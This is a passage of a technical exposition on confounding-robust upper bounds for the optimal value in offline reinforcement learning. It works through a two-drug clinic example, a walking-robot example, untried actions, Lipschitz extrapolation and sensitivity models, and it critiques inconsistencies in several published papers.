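An action's bound therefore falls below 1 by the fraction of the time the decision-maker chose it, multiplied by how far its average outcome then fell short of 1. This reduction is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for drug a and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for drug b.

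The high success rate of b only partly explains the high bound on V*. If b had failed every time the doctor used it, its bound would be 0.80, still above the 0.60 for a. The bound on V* takes the maximum over actions, so one rarely used action is enough to keep it high.

With two actions, at least one has a share of 50% or less of the logged choices, so the bound for a single step can never fall below 0.5. With ten actions, at least one has a share of 10% or less, and the bound can never fall below 0.9. The bound for an individual action can be much lower, and in this example we can conclude from the log that no policy starting with a can average more than 1.58.

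### Several logs

Logs from different decision-makers can help because the actions that are rare differ from log to log. V* depends on the process and not on who produced the data, so every log gives a valid bound on the same number. Li and colleagues compute the bound separately for each log, then take the minimum at each step and state over the logs that contain that state.

Suppose a second clinic chose b 70% of the time, with a mean of 0.6, and a 30% of the time, with a mean of 0.4. Its bounds are 0.82 for a and 0.72 for b, so its two-step bound on V* is 1.64. The minimum over the two clinics is 1.64, down from 1.96.

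A tighter bound than this minimum is possible, although Li and colleagues describe the minimum as the tightest estimate. The first clinic's data bound the average for a at 0.60, and the second's bound the average for b at 0.72. Taking the minimum across clinics for each action, and then the maximum over actions, gives 0.72 per step, or 1.44 in total. This order is always valid and never gives a higher bound than taking the maximum first.

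All of this requires the clinics to face the same process, including the same mix of hidden factors. If the second clinic's patients are healthier in some unrecorded way, its bound applies to a different V*. With finite logs, the error bars must also hold for all the logs at once.

### The walking robot

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that has to cross a hallway to reach a goal ten positions from the start. The state is the robot's position and whether it is stable. The robot can take a small or a big step.

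From a stable position, a small step moves the robot forward and keeps it stable. A big step leaves it in the same place and makes it unstable. When it is unstable, a hidden factor determines whether a small or a big step will restore its balance, with equal probability. The right step moves it forward and makes it stable again, for a reward of 1. The wrong step leaves it unstable in the same place, for a reward of −1.

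Two demonstrators that can sense the hidden factor produce the logs. The competent one always takes the right step when unstable. When stable, it takes a big step on purpose and then catches itself, much as people do when they walk. The incompetent one always takes the wrong step when unstable. The learner can't sense the hidden factor, so its best policy is to stay stable by taking small steps.

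| Robot at the start | True optimal value | Naive value, competent log | Naive value, incompetent log | Causal upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 5.0 | 10 | −23 | 9.0 |
| Stable | 5.5 | 10 | −42 | 9.5 |

The naive values ignore the hidden factor. In the competent demonstrator's log, every step from an unstable position succeeds, whatever its size, so being unstable seems to have no disadvantage, but the learner would succeed only half the time. The resulting values of 10 are above the true ones because this demonstrator acts optimally on better information, but they don't show the advantage of being stable. The values from the other log are far too low to be upper bounds, and they make stability look harmful. The causal bounds combine both logs, stay above the true values and correctly rank the stable position higher.

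The incompetent demonstrator's log gives a tighter bound on the immediate reward of a small step from an unstable position. Each demonstrator takes that step half the time. In the competent demonstrator's log, the reward is 1 each time, so Manski's bound is also 1. In the incompetent demonstrator's log, the reward is −1 each time, so the bound is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0, which is exactly the learner's true average. The bound assumes a reward of 1 whenever the demonstrator did not take the step, and this is correct here because the incompetent demonstrator avoided the step precisely when it would have worked.

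Some of the published figures are inconsistent, however. An appendix table gives the bounds at the start as 7.6 and 9.3 instead of 9.0 and 9.5. The printed reward formula also gives a full point for every small step from a stable position. The stable start would then be worth 10, which exceeds both versions of its bound. The reported 5.5 fits a reward of half a point for each of these steps except the last. The example is a fair illustration of how confounding misleads a naive method, but these inconsistencies make its numbers a poor test of the theorem.

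The appendix table also shows how loose the bound can be. For a stable robot, the bound stays at 9.3 from the start to position 4. It is still 7.6 two positions from the goal, although the true value there is 1.5. For visits where the demonstrator chose another action, the equation treats the robot as if it moved to the most valuable state in the hallway, so the bound depends little on the robot's actual position.

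### Processes with no fixed end

*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extends the equation to discounted processes with no last step by multiplying both next-state terms by γ and dropping the step index. If the situation in the running example recurs forever and γ is 0.9, the bound satisfies V̄ = 0.98 + 0.9 V̄, which gives 9.8, compared with the trivial bound of 10.

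They prove that the new equation has exactly one solution and that repeated updates converge to it. The update is a contraction, like the ordinary Bellman update, because the shares β and 1 − β add up to 1. The solution is an upper bound because updates that start from V* never go below it. The first update gives at least as much as the true Bellman update, which leaves V* unchanged. Further updates can't go below V* either, so their limit is at least V*. The printed proof includes the false claim that an update never lowers any table of values. In the running example, an update lowers a value of 1,000 to 900.98. But the claim is true for V*, which is the only case the proof requires.

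Juliani and colleagues assume that every action has a positive probability in every state of the log. With discounting, γ alone makes the updates converge, so the assumption only ensures that the logged averages exist. It matters more in a version by Li and colleagues that has no discounting and uses the same equation at every step. In that version, if some action never occurs in a state, that state's bound is r_max plus the highest bound in any state. When r_max is positive, no finite table can satisfy this, because that state's bound would have to exceed the highest one. In continuous control, any exact action has probability zero, so the neural version of the method must use approximations.

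### Earlier bounds on a single policy

The method builds on earlier work that bounds the value of one given policy. Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive the following upper bound for a policy π:

$$\overline V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \beta(a\mid s)\Big[\pi(a\mid s)\Big(\tilde r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,\overline V^{\pi}(s')\Big) + \big(1-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\Big(r_{\max}+\gamma\max_{s'}\overline V^{\pi}(s')\Big)\Big]$$

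The upper bound weights the logged result by the probability that π would have made the same choice as the decision-maker, and gives the remaining weight to the largest possible reward and the highest next value. The lower bound uses the smallest reward and the lowest next value instead. If π always picks the same action in a given state, the formula reduces to the expression that Li and colleagues maximise, so their equation chooses the most favourable action in every state.

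In the two-step example, without discounting, "always a" is worth between 0.80 and 1.20, and "always b" between 0.36 and 1.96. Even copying the doctor's proportions is risky. A policy that randomly picks a 80% of the time and b 20% of the time is worth between 0.71 and 1.35. The doctor averaged 1.16, but the random policy doesn't use what the doctor knew about which patients should get which drug.

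Zhang and Bareinboim test their bounds on a grid where wind pushes the agent. The wind is an input to the logged policy but not to the policy under evaluation. The bounds contain the true values, which standard methods, including Q-learning, miss. Zhang and Bareinboim also state that the bounds are sharp, meaning that no method can tighten them without further assumptions.

Some researchers do add assumptions. Kausik and colleagues describe several methods that assume a limit on how strongly the hidden factor can influence the logged choices. For one-step problems, Sharma and colleagues assume that the decision-maker always took the best action given everything they knew, and that the learner knows limits on how far the best action beats the others. The weakest form of this assumption sets no minimum advantage for the best action. Under it, in the running example, b would have averaged at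 most 0.5 among patients who got a, so b's overall mean is at most 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. The same reasoning gives 0.58 for a. The bound on V* still falls from 1.96 to 1.16, which is what the doctor achieved. This bound is valid only if the doctor chose the better drug every time.

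## States and actions that the log never contains

If the decision-maker never chose an action in some state, that action's share of the logged choices there is zero, so Manski's upper bound on its expected reward is the largest possible reward. Ruling out confounding doesn't tighten the bound, because there are no observations to average. Any tighter bound has to come from another assumption.

Sometimes the log contains a state but not every action available in it. For example, the clinic may have seen many patients in a certain condition and given all of them drug a. The log can also lack a state entirely, because no patient had a particular condition at a particular visit. An untried action is easier to overlook, since the logged actions in the same state still produce a value. A missing state has no data from which to compute a value, so the programmer has to supply one.

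In a variant of the running example, the doctor always chose a and never tried b. The mean reward of a is 0.5, which we treat as exact. The true mean of b could be anything from 0 to 1, so V* could be anything from 1 to 2, and more data on a would not narrow this range. The table compares four ways to handle b. The third row assumes that the mean rewards of a and b differ by at most 0.2.

| Treatment of b | Limit on b per step | Resulting number for V* | When it is an upper bound |
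|---|---|---|---|
| Assign the trivial bound | 1 | 2.0 | Always |
| Skip b | None | 1.0 | Only if b is no better than a |
| Extrapolate from a | 0.7 | 1.4 | If the assumed limit on the difference is correct |
| Use known transitions | 1 | 2.0 | If the list of possible transitions is complete |

Knowing the transitions doesn't help here, because the unknown is b's reward. It can help a lot in longer processes.

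### The trivial bound and the R-max rule

The safe choice is to give every missing entry the trivial bound, (H − h + 1) r_max at step h. This is often called the R-max rule, after an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002. Their learner treats any action it has tried too few times as leading to an imaginary state that gives the largest reward forever. If this makes the action's estimated value the highest, the learner tries it and observes the result. An offline learner can't try the action, but the bound is still valid.

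Reboul and Halconruy give the maximum bonus to state-action pairs without data, which has the same effect and also covers every action in a state missing from the log. The causal Bellman equation bounds the value of an untried action by r_max plus the highest bound of any state at the next step. This is lower than the trivial bound only if every state at the next step has a bound below its own trivial one.

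In the variant, the bound on V* is 2, which is no tighter than it would be without the log. The log does still limit a policy that starts with a, which can average at most 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. This holds even if the doctor had hidden information, because the doctor chose a on every visit.

### How one trivial entry spreads

Suppose that a learner knows the process exactly, except for one untried action in one state. It gives that action the trivial bound and works backwards. Each earlier state then inherits part of the excess, in proportion to the chance of moving to the affected state. At the start, the bound exceeds V* by at most

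$$\Pr(\text{reaching the state}) \times \big(\text{trivial bound} - Q^*\big)$$

where the probability is the highest that any policy can achieve. To see why, take the policy that looks best under the inflated values. If we replace the trivial entry with the true Q*, that policy's total can't exceed V*, and the replacement lowers the total by the excess times the chance of getting there and taking the action. An excess of 8 in a state that no policy reaches more than 1% of the time therefore adds at most 0.08.

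The causal recursion has no such protection, because it assumes the best next state for every visit on which the decision-maker chose another action. Consider a ten-step process where the decision-maker chose each of two actions half the time in every logged state, with a mean reward of 0.5. Each step adds 0.75 to the bound, for a total of 7.5. If the process also has a state at step 6 that the log never contains, that state's trivial bound is 5, because five steps remain, while the bound for logged states at that step is 3.75.

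The bound at every step-5 state rises by half of this 1.25 excess, even if no action there leads to the missing state. The increase is the same at all of these states, so it passes in full to step 4 and on to the start, where the bound is now 8.125. With one missing state at every step from 2 to 10, the bound at the start is 9.5, compared with a trivial bound of 10.

A cap at the trivial bound doesn't fix this, because 9.5 is already below the bound and a cap can't raise a number that is too low. Caps help with impossibly high numbers, such as a sum of bonuses that exceeds the largest total reward. They also stop the runaway growth that an untried action causes when the causal equation has no discounting and no step index.

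Capping the values can even make a valid bound invalid if the cap comes from the log. Juliani and colleagues cap their values at the largest logged reward divided by 1 − γ. If γ is 0.9 and drug a always earned 0.5, this cap is 5. But V* would be 10 if the untried drug always earned 1.

### How Li and colleagues fill the gaps

Li and colleagues' theorem handles untried actions safely, but their algorithm skips state-action pairs that the log doesn't contain and takes the maximum over the remaining actions. In the variant, the theorem gives a bound of 2.0 and the algorithm gives 1.0. If b always succeeds, V* is 2.0, so the algorithm's bound is half the true value.

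The convergence result for processes without a step index assumes that every state-action pair has a positive probability in the log, so a large enough log will contain every pair. The algorithm skips pairs that are missing from the log, but the guarantee doesn't cover pairs that have zero probability of appearing there.

Using several logs can make matters worse. Suppose the first clinic always chose a, and the second is the one from the previous section, whose bounds were 0.82 for a and 0.72 for b. Over two steps, the first log gives a bound of 1.0 if the algorithm skips b, which never appears there, and the second log gives 1.64. The algorithm takes the minimum at each state, so it returns 1.0 and discards the valid bound from the broader log. But b's true mean could be 0.7, which would make V* 1.4 and the bound of 1.0 invalid.

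In three of their four main grid worlds, Li and colleagues include a log from a fully random policy, which tends to try every action. This doesn't prevent the problem, because the minimum can still come from a narrower log.

Taking the minimum over logs separately for each action, the tighter order from the previous section, also fixes this, as long as an action missing from every log gets the trivial bound. In the example, this gives 0.5 for a and 0.72 for b, so the bound on V* is 1.44.

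The same failure can occur with the walking robot. The learner's best action from a stable position is a small step, but the competent demonstrator always takes a big step there, so its log never contains the small one. Suppose each run starts from a stable position and stops after 11 steps. At step 11, this demonstrator is stable again, halfway along the hallway, and its log contains only a big step, which earns 0. Leaving out the small step gives a bound of 0, but a small step would earn a positive reward. Adding the other demonstrator's log can't help, because taking a minimum can't raise the bound. This failure doesn't appear in the published table, which gives one value for each combination of position and stability, not a separate value for each step. All the table's values are at least as high as the reported true ones.

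For states that none of the logs contains, Li and colleagues suggest, in a footnote, the value (H − h) r_max. This appears to be too low by r_max. They define V* at step h as the expected sum of the H − h + 1 rewards from step h to step H, and their recursion starts from 0 at step H + 1. At step H, the formula gives 0 even though one reward remains.

The paper correctly caps the next state's value at (H − h) r_max, and the footnote may have reused that limit. The limit would fit a condition elsewhere in the paper that sets the potential function to 0 at step H, but it doesn't fit the theorem or the definition of V*, so the footnote's limit should have one more r_max added.

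The maximum over next states is also unclear. In the theorem it must cover all states, because an action on an unseen visit might have led to a state that the log lacks. The pseudo-code gives no initial values, so for a state missing from the log in use, the update would take a maximum over an empty set of actions. The footnote doesn't settle this, since it covers only states missing from every log.

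The initial value therefore matters. Suppose that at both steps of a two-step process the decision-maker chose each of two actions half the time, with a mean reward of 0.2. The second-step bound for the logged state is 0.6. If the best next state is the logged one, the first-step bound is

$$0.5\,(0.2+0.6)+0.5\,(1+0.6)=1.2$$

Now suppose the process has another second-step state that is absent from the log, where some action always earns 1. Including it changes the last 0.6 to 1 and raises the bound to 1.4. V* can be that high if the logged state is worth its full 0.6 and if one first-step action would have earned 1 and led to the missing state every time the decision-maker chose the other action.

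If missing states start at 0, the program effectively leaves them out of the maximum and returns 1.2, which is too low. If they start at a very large number, the cap reduces it to (H − h) r_max, the trivial bound for the next state, so in this case the cap repairs the calculation and the program returns 1.4.

### Why maximising over logged actions does not bound V*

Skipping untried actions is standard practice in offline learning, where it serves a different purpose. Let A_log(s) be the set of actions that the log contains in state s. With an unlimited, unconfounded log, the restricted recursion is

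$$V^{\log}_h(s)=\max_{a\in A_{\log}(s)}\Big[r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\log}_{h+1}(s')\Big]$$

V^log is the value of the best policy that uses only logged actions, so it can't exceed V*. Adding error bars to an estimate of V^log gives an upper bound on V^log, but V* may be higher than that bound.

*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) uses a related update that multiplies each action's value by a filter ζ(s′, a′) before taking the maximum. If the filter is 1 for well-covered state-action pairs and 0 for the rest, the update gives poorly covered actions a value of zero. This is another form of pessimism. It is sensible for choosing a policy, but it is the opposite of the R-max rule that an upper bound needs.

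Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Galesloot and colleagues build on, is more cautious still. If a pair's count in the log is at or below a set threshold, the new policy must keep the old policy's probability for that pair. Only the remaining probability can move to the action that looks best. In the original running example, with 80 choices of a and 20 of b at each step, a threshold of 50 forces the new policy to keep choosing b 20% of the time. The other 80% can only go to a, so SPIBB returns the doctor's own policy.

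V^log equals V* if some optimal policy uses only logged actions. This condition is the idea behind single-policy coverage, and it may well be reasonable when the log comes from experts. But the log isn't enough to check it, because finding out whether a missing action is better than the logged ones would require data on that action.

### Extrapolating from a logged neighbour

When states and actions are measurements or doses, a nearby log entry may be informative. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. Suppose that Q* at step h has constant L_h, and that the log contains a pair (s_i, a_i) with an upper bound Q̄, including any allowance for noise or confounding. Then for any other pair,

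$$Q_h^*(s,a)\;\le\; Q_h^*(s_i,a_i)+L_h\,d_i\;\le\;\overline Q_h(s_i,a_i)+L_h\,d_i$$

where d_i is the distance between the two pairs. Every logged pair gives such a limit, so we can take the smallest, or the trivial bound if that is smaller still.

If a and b are two doses of one drug, 0.1 apart on some scale, and the mean reward changes by at most 2 per unit, then the mean reward of b is at most 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Since the first dose doesn't affect the second step, the bound on V* is 1.4. If a and b are unrelated drugs, there is no natural distance between them, and choosing a distance amounts to guessing how different their effects are.

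For longer processes, the constant depends on how quickly small differences grow. *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives how one Bellman optimality update changes it. Let L_r be the constant for rewards and L_P the constant for transitions. If the next-step values have constant L_f, the updated values have constant L_r + γ L_P L_f. The first term covers the difference in immediate reward. For the second, starting points a distance d apart lead to next states about L_P d apart, whose values differ by at most L_f L_P d. Taking the best next action doesn't increase the constant. Repeating the update from the end gives, with n steps left,

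$$L^{(n)}=L_r\big(1+\gamma L_P+(\gamma L_P)^2+\dots+(\gamma L_P)^{n-1}\big)$$

With ten steps, no discounting and L_r = 1, the constant is about 2 if L_P is 0.5, 10 if L_P is 1, and 1,023 if L_P is 2. In the last case, a logged neighbour must be within about 0.01 to improve on the trivial bound of 10, even if the neighbour has a value of zero. Extrapolation is therefore most useful in processes where nearby starting points stay close together.

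The constants have to come from knowledge of the process. Even without noise, the steepest slope between logged points is only a minimum for the true constant. In the variant, where the log contains a single action, it gives no information about the slope between a and b. If the constant used is too small, the upper bound may be too low.

*Batch mode reinforcement learning based on the synthesis of artificial trajectories* (Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, 2012) uses Lipschitz assumptions to estimate the value of a given policy from artificial runs, which join logged transitions into sequences that the log doesn't contain. Starting from the initial state, the method finds the logged transition closest to that state and the policy's action there. It adds the transition's reward to the run's total, moves to the recorded next state, and repeats until the last step. It never uses a transition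 twice, which keeps the random disturbances independent. The estimate is the average total over p artificial runs of T steps.

They prove that the bias of this estimate is at most C α. Here α is the smallest radius such that every ball of that radius in the state-action space contains at least pT logged pairs, so it is large if the log has a hole anywhere. The other factor is

$$C=L_\rho\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\;\sum_{i=0}^{T-t-1}\big(L_f(1+L_h)\big)^i$$

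where L_ρ, L_f and L_h are now the constants of the reward, the transitions and the policy.

The paper's test problem shows how quickly C grows. It has 15 steps, and the next state is the sine of π/2 times the sum of state, action and noise. The transition constant is therefore π/2, the policy's is 1/2, and C is about 47,000. Even with an α of 0.01, the bias is only guaranteed to stay below about 470, although the expected total reward in this problem can't exceed 2.4. The actual bias can be much smaller, but the guarantee doesn't show that it is.

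The result also concerns one policy at a time, so it doesn't bound V*. For a deterministic process, the inequality at the start of this subsection does. Each logged transition i then gives the exact reward r_i and next state y_i for its pair, and

$$\overline Q^{(n)}(s,a)=\min_i\Big[r_i+\max_{a'}\overline Q^{(n-1)}(y_i,a')+L^{(n)}d_i\Big]$$

is an upper bound for every pair, logged or not. The maximum has to cover all actions, and it can, because the previous round has already bounded the unlogged ones.

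Fonteneau and colleagues also bound the returns of policies in deterministic processes. They use these bounds to find policies with good guaranteed performance and to choose which further transitions to collect. *Min Max Generalization for Two-stage Deterministic Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (2012) is about choosing actions that do well in the worst case, whereas an upper bound on V* needs the best case. It covers two-stage problems and leaves longer ones to future work.

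### Knowing which transitions are possible

Sometimes the possible next states are known even though their probabilities aren't. For example, a robot can't jump across a room in one step, and some medical conditions never improve from severe to healthy between two visits. The interval model of Galesloot and colleagues relies on such knowledge. In it, an untried action has no counts to narrow its intervals, so nearly all of the probability could go to any one of its possible next states, but none can go to any other state.

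An untried action is then worth at most r_max plus the highest bound among its possible next states. Suppose six steps remain, rewards are at most 1, and the action can lead only to two well-logged states with bounds of 2.0 and 2.5. Its bound is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, instead of the trivial 6. The same rule works for a state missing from the log if the learner knows where each action there can lead. If some of those next states are also missing, the backward recursion has already bounded them the same way.

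The list of possible transitions can't safely come from the log. A transition with a probability of 3% has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 100 tries. If the learner treats that transition as impossible, and it leads to a high-value state, the bound can fall below V*.

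## Why the bounds stay above the optimal value, and what tightens them

In the running example, an unlimited log that may be confounded gives an upper bound of 1.96. But V* could be as low as 0.80 if each drug would have failed for every patient who got the other one. The source of the gap between the bound and V* determines whether a better calculation could lower the bound.

### Sharp bounds and close bounds

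An upper bound is sharp if the data and assumptions allow no smaller one, and close if it lies near V*. To show that a bound is sharp, it is enough to describe a possible world that would produce the same log and in which V* equals the bound. For the bound of 1.96, this is the world where b would have worked for every patient who got a. The bound is therefore sharp, even if V* is actually 0.80.

Juliani and colleagues write that their discounted version of the causal Bellman equation converges to a "tight" upper bound, but their theorem proves only that the equation has exactly one solution and that this solution is at least V*. The trivial bound, r_max/(1 − γ), is also at least V* and is the only solution of V = r_max + γV, so these two properties don't show that a bound is tight.

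If "tight" means sharp, the claim is still correct for the exact equation and an unlimited log from one decision-maker. In one possible world, each action would have earned r_max and led to the state with the highest bound on every visit where the decision-maker chose something else. This world is consistent with the log, which records outcomes only for the actions taken. The ordinary Bellman equation there is the same as the causal one, so V* equals the bound. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim similarly describe a matching lower bound in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* as the return in a worst-case environment compatible with the data.

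The theorem doesn't show that the bound is tight in the sense of being close to V*. When the running example's situation recurs forever and γ is 0.9, the bound is 9.8, but V* could be anything from 4 to 9.8. Sharpness also depends on prior knowledge. Someone who knows that a robot can't jump to an arbitrary position in one step can rule out the imagined world above, and may then find a smaller valid bound. Juliani and colleagues list tighter bounds from prior knowledge as future work.

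### Different worlds with the same log

A bound is computed from the log alone, so it is the same in any two worlds that produce the same log. To be valid in both, it must be at least the larger of their optimal values. In the world with the smaller V*, the bound therefore exceeds V* by at least the difference between the two optimal values.

The pair of confounded processes from Kausik and colleagues shows how little confounding this takes. Their theorem concerns the value of one fixed policy, but in one version of the construction that policy is optimal in both processes. There are two states, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0. Action 1 leads to the reward-1 state when a hidden factor is "on" and to the reward-0 state when it is "off". Action 2 always leads to the reward-0 state.

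| | Factor is on | Action 1 chosen when on | Action 1 chosen when off | Action 1 then pays, share of log | Action 1 then fails, share of log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 60% | 40% | 60% | 24% | 24% |
| World B | 40% | 60% | 40% | 24% | 24% |

The last two columns are the same, so the logs look the same in both worlds. A learner that always takes action 1 reaches the rewarded state 60% of the time in world A and 40% of the time in world B. Over ten moves, V* is 6 in world A and 4 in world B, so a bound computed from these logs must be at least 6 to be valid in both.

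This pair of worlds gives only a minimum for the upper bound. Action 1 makes up 48% of the log and yields a reward of 1 half the time, so the causal Bellman equation gives a bound of 0.48 × 0.5 + 0.52 × 1 = 0.76 per move, or 7.6 over ten moves. A third world, with stronger confounding, has an optimal value of 7.6.

### What more data can remove

More data from the same decision-maker removes only the sampling error. The table shows bounds on V* for the running example at 95% confidence. The last column covers the variant where the doctor never tried b.

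| Decisions at each step | No confounding | Possible confounding | b missing from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1.86 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.81 | 1.96 | 2 |
| Unlimited | 1.80 | 1.96 | 2 |

As the log grows, the bound without confounding approaches V*, which is 1.80 if the logged means are the true ones. With possible confounding, the bound approaches 1.96 instead. In the first column, the 0.06 gap between 1.86 and 1.80 is all sampling error, which a larger log would remove. In the second column, going from 10,000 decisions to an unlimited number lowers the bound by only about 0.03.

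### Best cases that can't all be true

A bound can also be too high because it combines best cases that contradict each other. Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The first toss pays 1 for heads and the second pays 1 for tails. The expected total is 1, whatever the probability of heads. But a calculation that takes the best case for each toss separately gives 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, which would require the same coin to have a 0.7 probability of heads on the first toss and 0.3 on the second.

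Most backward recursions in this field choose the most favourable probabilities separately for each state, action and step. These best cases may all occur together if the true process can differ at every step, as with the causal Bellman equation. When the learner knows that the process stays the same, the recursion does not use that knowledge.

Kausik and colleagues compare the two approaches for lower bounds on a single policy's value. One picks the worst case separately at each step, and the other requires a single set of transition probabilities for all steps. They prove that, with unlimited data, the second is never looser. In a test on a grid with 16 states and eight steps, its bound was at least as good in every state. Searching for the best case instead of the worst would give upper bounds. Requiring a single set of probabilities makes the calculation harder, because the problem is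 no longer convex.

A bound can also be loose because it allows for errors that are unlikely to occur together. With 10,000 decisions at each step, the bound of 1.86 allows for b's sample mean being 0.030 too low at both steps, or 0.061 in total. Two independent samples are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. A single 95% Hoeffding error bar for the sum of the two means is 0.039. V* is the value of one fixed policy, so one such error bar is enough, and the bound falls to 1.84. However, the learner now has to compare whole policies. There are only four here, but the number grows exponentially with the number of states and steps.

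Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study a joint limit of this kind for long-run average reward. They measure how far the whole table of estimated frequencies is from the truth, instead of giving each entry its own range. They prove that the resulting cautious estimate is the least conservative one available in a precise statistical sense. Computing it exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

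### How slack adds up over the horizon

Small excesses at each step can add up to a large gap at the start. Let the slack e_h(s, a) be the amount by which the upper bound for a pair exceeds its true update:

$$e_h(s,a)=\overline Q_h(s,a)-\Big[r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,\overline V_{h+1}(s')\Big]$$

If the bound in each state is the highest one over actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}e_h\Big]\;\le\;\overline V_1(s)-V_1^*(s)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\bar\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}e_h\Big]$$

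where π* is the optimal policy and π̄ picks the action with the highest upper bound. For the right-hand inequality, take the action that π̄ picks. The gap at its state is at most the slack there plus the average gap at the next step, because V* is at least the value of taking that action and then acting optimally. Repeating this until the last step adds up the slack. The left-hand inequality follows in the same way from the optimal action.

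So slack matters only in states these policies reach. If the doctor in the running example actually chose at random, b's true mean would be 0.9, and the confounded limit of 0.98 would have a slack of 0.08 per step. The gap would be 0.16 over two steps, 0.8 over ten and 8 over a hundred.

Uncertain transitions can loosen the bound more, because an error in the next state affects all later rewards. If a calculation shifts 1% of probability from a state with zero value to one that gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, the slack at step h is 0.01 × (H − h). The total can reach 0.45 over ten steps and 49.5 over a hundred, which is about half the trivial bound.

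Kausik and colleagues prove that when a hidden factor has influence ε, some error of order εH is unavoidable in estimating a policy's value, while the error guarantees for their methods are of order εH². This leaves a similar gap, and it is not clear from their theorems whether better methods could close it or whether harder examples exist.

### Why an upward bias is no guarantee

The naive estimate is also too high on average. Li, Kuhn and Sutter note that this bias, known as the optimizer's curse, arises even when each policy's estimate is unbiased.

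Suppose two actions each succeed half the time, and the log contains 50 tries of each. The larger of the two sample means is about 0.54 on average. But in about 20% of logs, both means fall below 0.5, so even the larger one underestimates the optimal value.

When one action is clearly better, the upward bias almost disappears, because chance rarely changes which action looks best. In the running example, if the true means are 0.5 and 0.9 and each step has 20 observations of b, the naive estimate falls below the true V* of 1.8 in about 37% of logs. With a larger log, that share would rise to slightly less than half, but the errors would be smaller. An upper bound at 95% confidence falls below V* in at most 5% of logs, whichever action is best.

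The bias doesn't protect against confounding either. An unlimited log has no sampling error, so the naive estimate is exactly 1.8, although V* may be 1.96.

### Logs from different decision-makers

Li and colleagues combine bounds from several logs because different doctors neglect different actions. In the extreme case, a clinic gives b to everyone, and b's true mean can be read exactly from its log because hidden knowledge can't affect who gets the drug. One such clinic for each drug would be enough to determine V* in the running example without further assumptions.

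Real clinics are rarely that uniform. For the two clinics compared earlier, taking the minimum for each action first gave a bound of 1.44, against 1.64 for the minimum of the finished bounds. The lower figure is sharp, as a group of 100 typical patients shows:

| Which drugs would work | Patients | Given b at the first clinic | Given a at the second clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 18 | 12 |
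| Only a | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Only b | 32 | 0 | 18 |
| Neither | 8 | 0 | 0 |

At the first clinic, b works for 18 of the 20 patients who get it, and a works for 40 of the other 80. At the second, b works for 42 of the 70 patients who get it, and a works for 12 of the other 30. These are the success rates in the two logs. Overall, b would work for 72 of the 100 patients, so V* in this world is 0.72 per step, or 1.44 over two steps.

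An analyst must assume that both clinics face the same process. The analyst can sometimes refute this assumption, for example if the two clinics' limits contradict each other, but agreement between the limits doesn't prove it.

### Assumed limits on confounding

Some of the worlds that keep a bound high are far-fetched. For the optimal value to equal the bound of 1.96, the doctor must have given treatment a only to patients for whom treatment b was certain to work. A sensitivity model rules out such extremes by limiting how strongly the hidden factor can affect the logged choice.

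The version in Kausik and colleagues uses odds, meaning the probability of choosing an action divided by the probability of not choosing it. With β(a | s) as the overall share of a, and β(a | s, u) as the share when the hidden factor is u, they assume

$$\frac1\Gamma\;\le\;\frac{\beta(a\mid s,u)\,/\,\big(1-\beta(a\mid s,u)\big)}{\beta(a\mid s)\,/\,\big(1-\beta(a\mid s)\big)}\;\le\;\Gamma$$

If Γ is 1, there is no confounding. If Γ is 2, the hidden factor can at most double or halve the odds of choosing an action. The doctor who chose b 20% of the time overall may then have chosen it for between 11% and 33% of patients of any given type.

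This limits how unrepresentative the patients who got b can be. To undo the distortion, the learner reweights their outcomes. Each weight must lie between β + (1 − β)/Γ and β + Γ(1 − β), where β means β(a | s), and the weights must average 1. For an upper bound, the best outcomes get the largest weight and the rest get the smallest. Under these constraints, the largest weight goes to the top 1/(Γ + 1) of outcomes, or the top third when Γ is 2.

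In the running example, 10% of b's outcomes were failures, and each failure has a weight of at least 0.2 + 0.8/Γ. So b's true mean is at most 1 − 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8/Γ).

| Γ | Limit on b per step | Bound on V* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.940 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 0.964 | 1.93 |
| No limit | 0.980 | 1.96 |

Reversing the same weights gives lower limits. For any Γ below 5, the lower limit for b is above the upper limit for a, so we can conclude from the log that b is the better drug. A Γ of 1.625 is just large enough to allow both world A and world B. Using this value reduces the bound from 7.6 to 6.0, which equals V* in world A.

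The weighting is not very useful unless it depends on the particular data. Kausik and colleagues also consider a cruder lower bound, the ordinary estimate of a policy's value minus a worst-case allowance. With Γ = 1 + ε, the allowance is at least εH²/2. For H = 8 steps and Γ = 2, that is 32, but no policy can earn more than 8 when each reward is at most 1.

When there are too many states to keep a table entry for each, fitted Q-iteration trains a regression to predict the reward plus the best next value from the state and action, then repeats this with the updated values. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, build a sensitivity model into each regression. Their method must estimate the quantile that separates outcomes with large weights from those with small ones, and they add a correction that reduces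 the effect of errors in this estimate. They also show how the resulting bounds can warm-start an optimistic online learner. With a finite log, a regression only estimates a bound, so a strict guarantee would have to allow for the regression's error.

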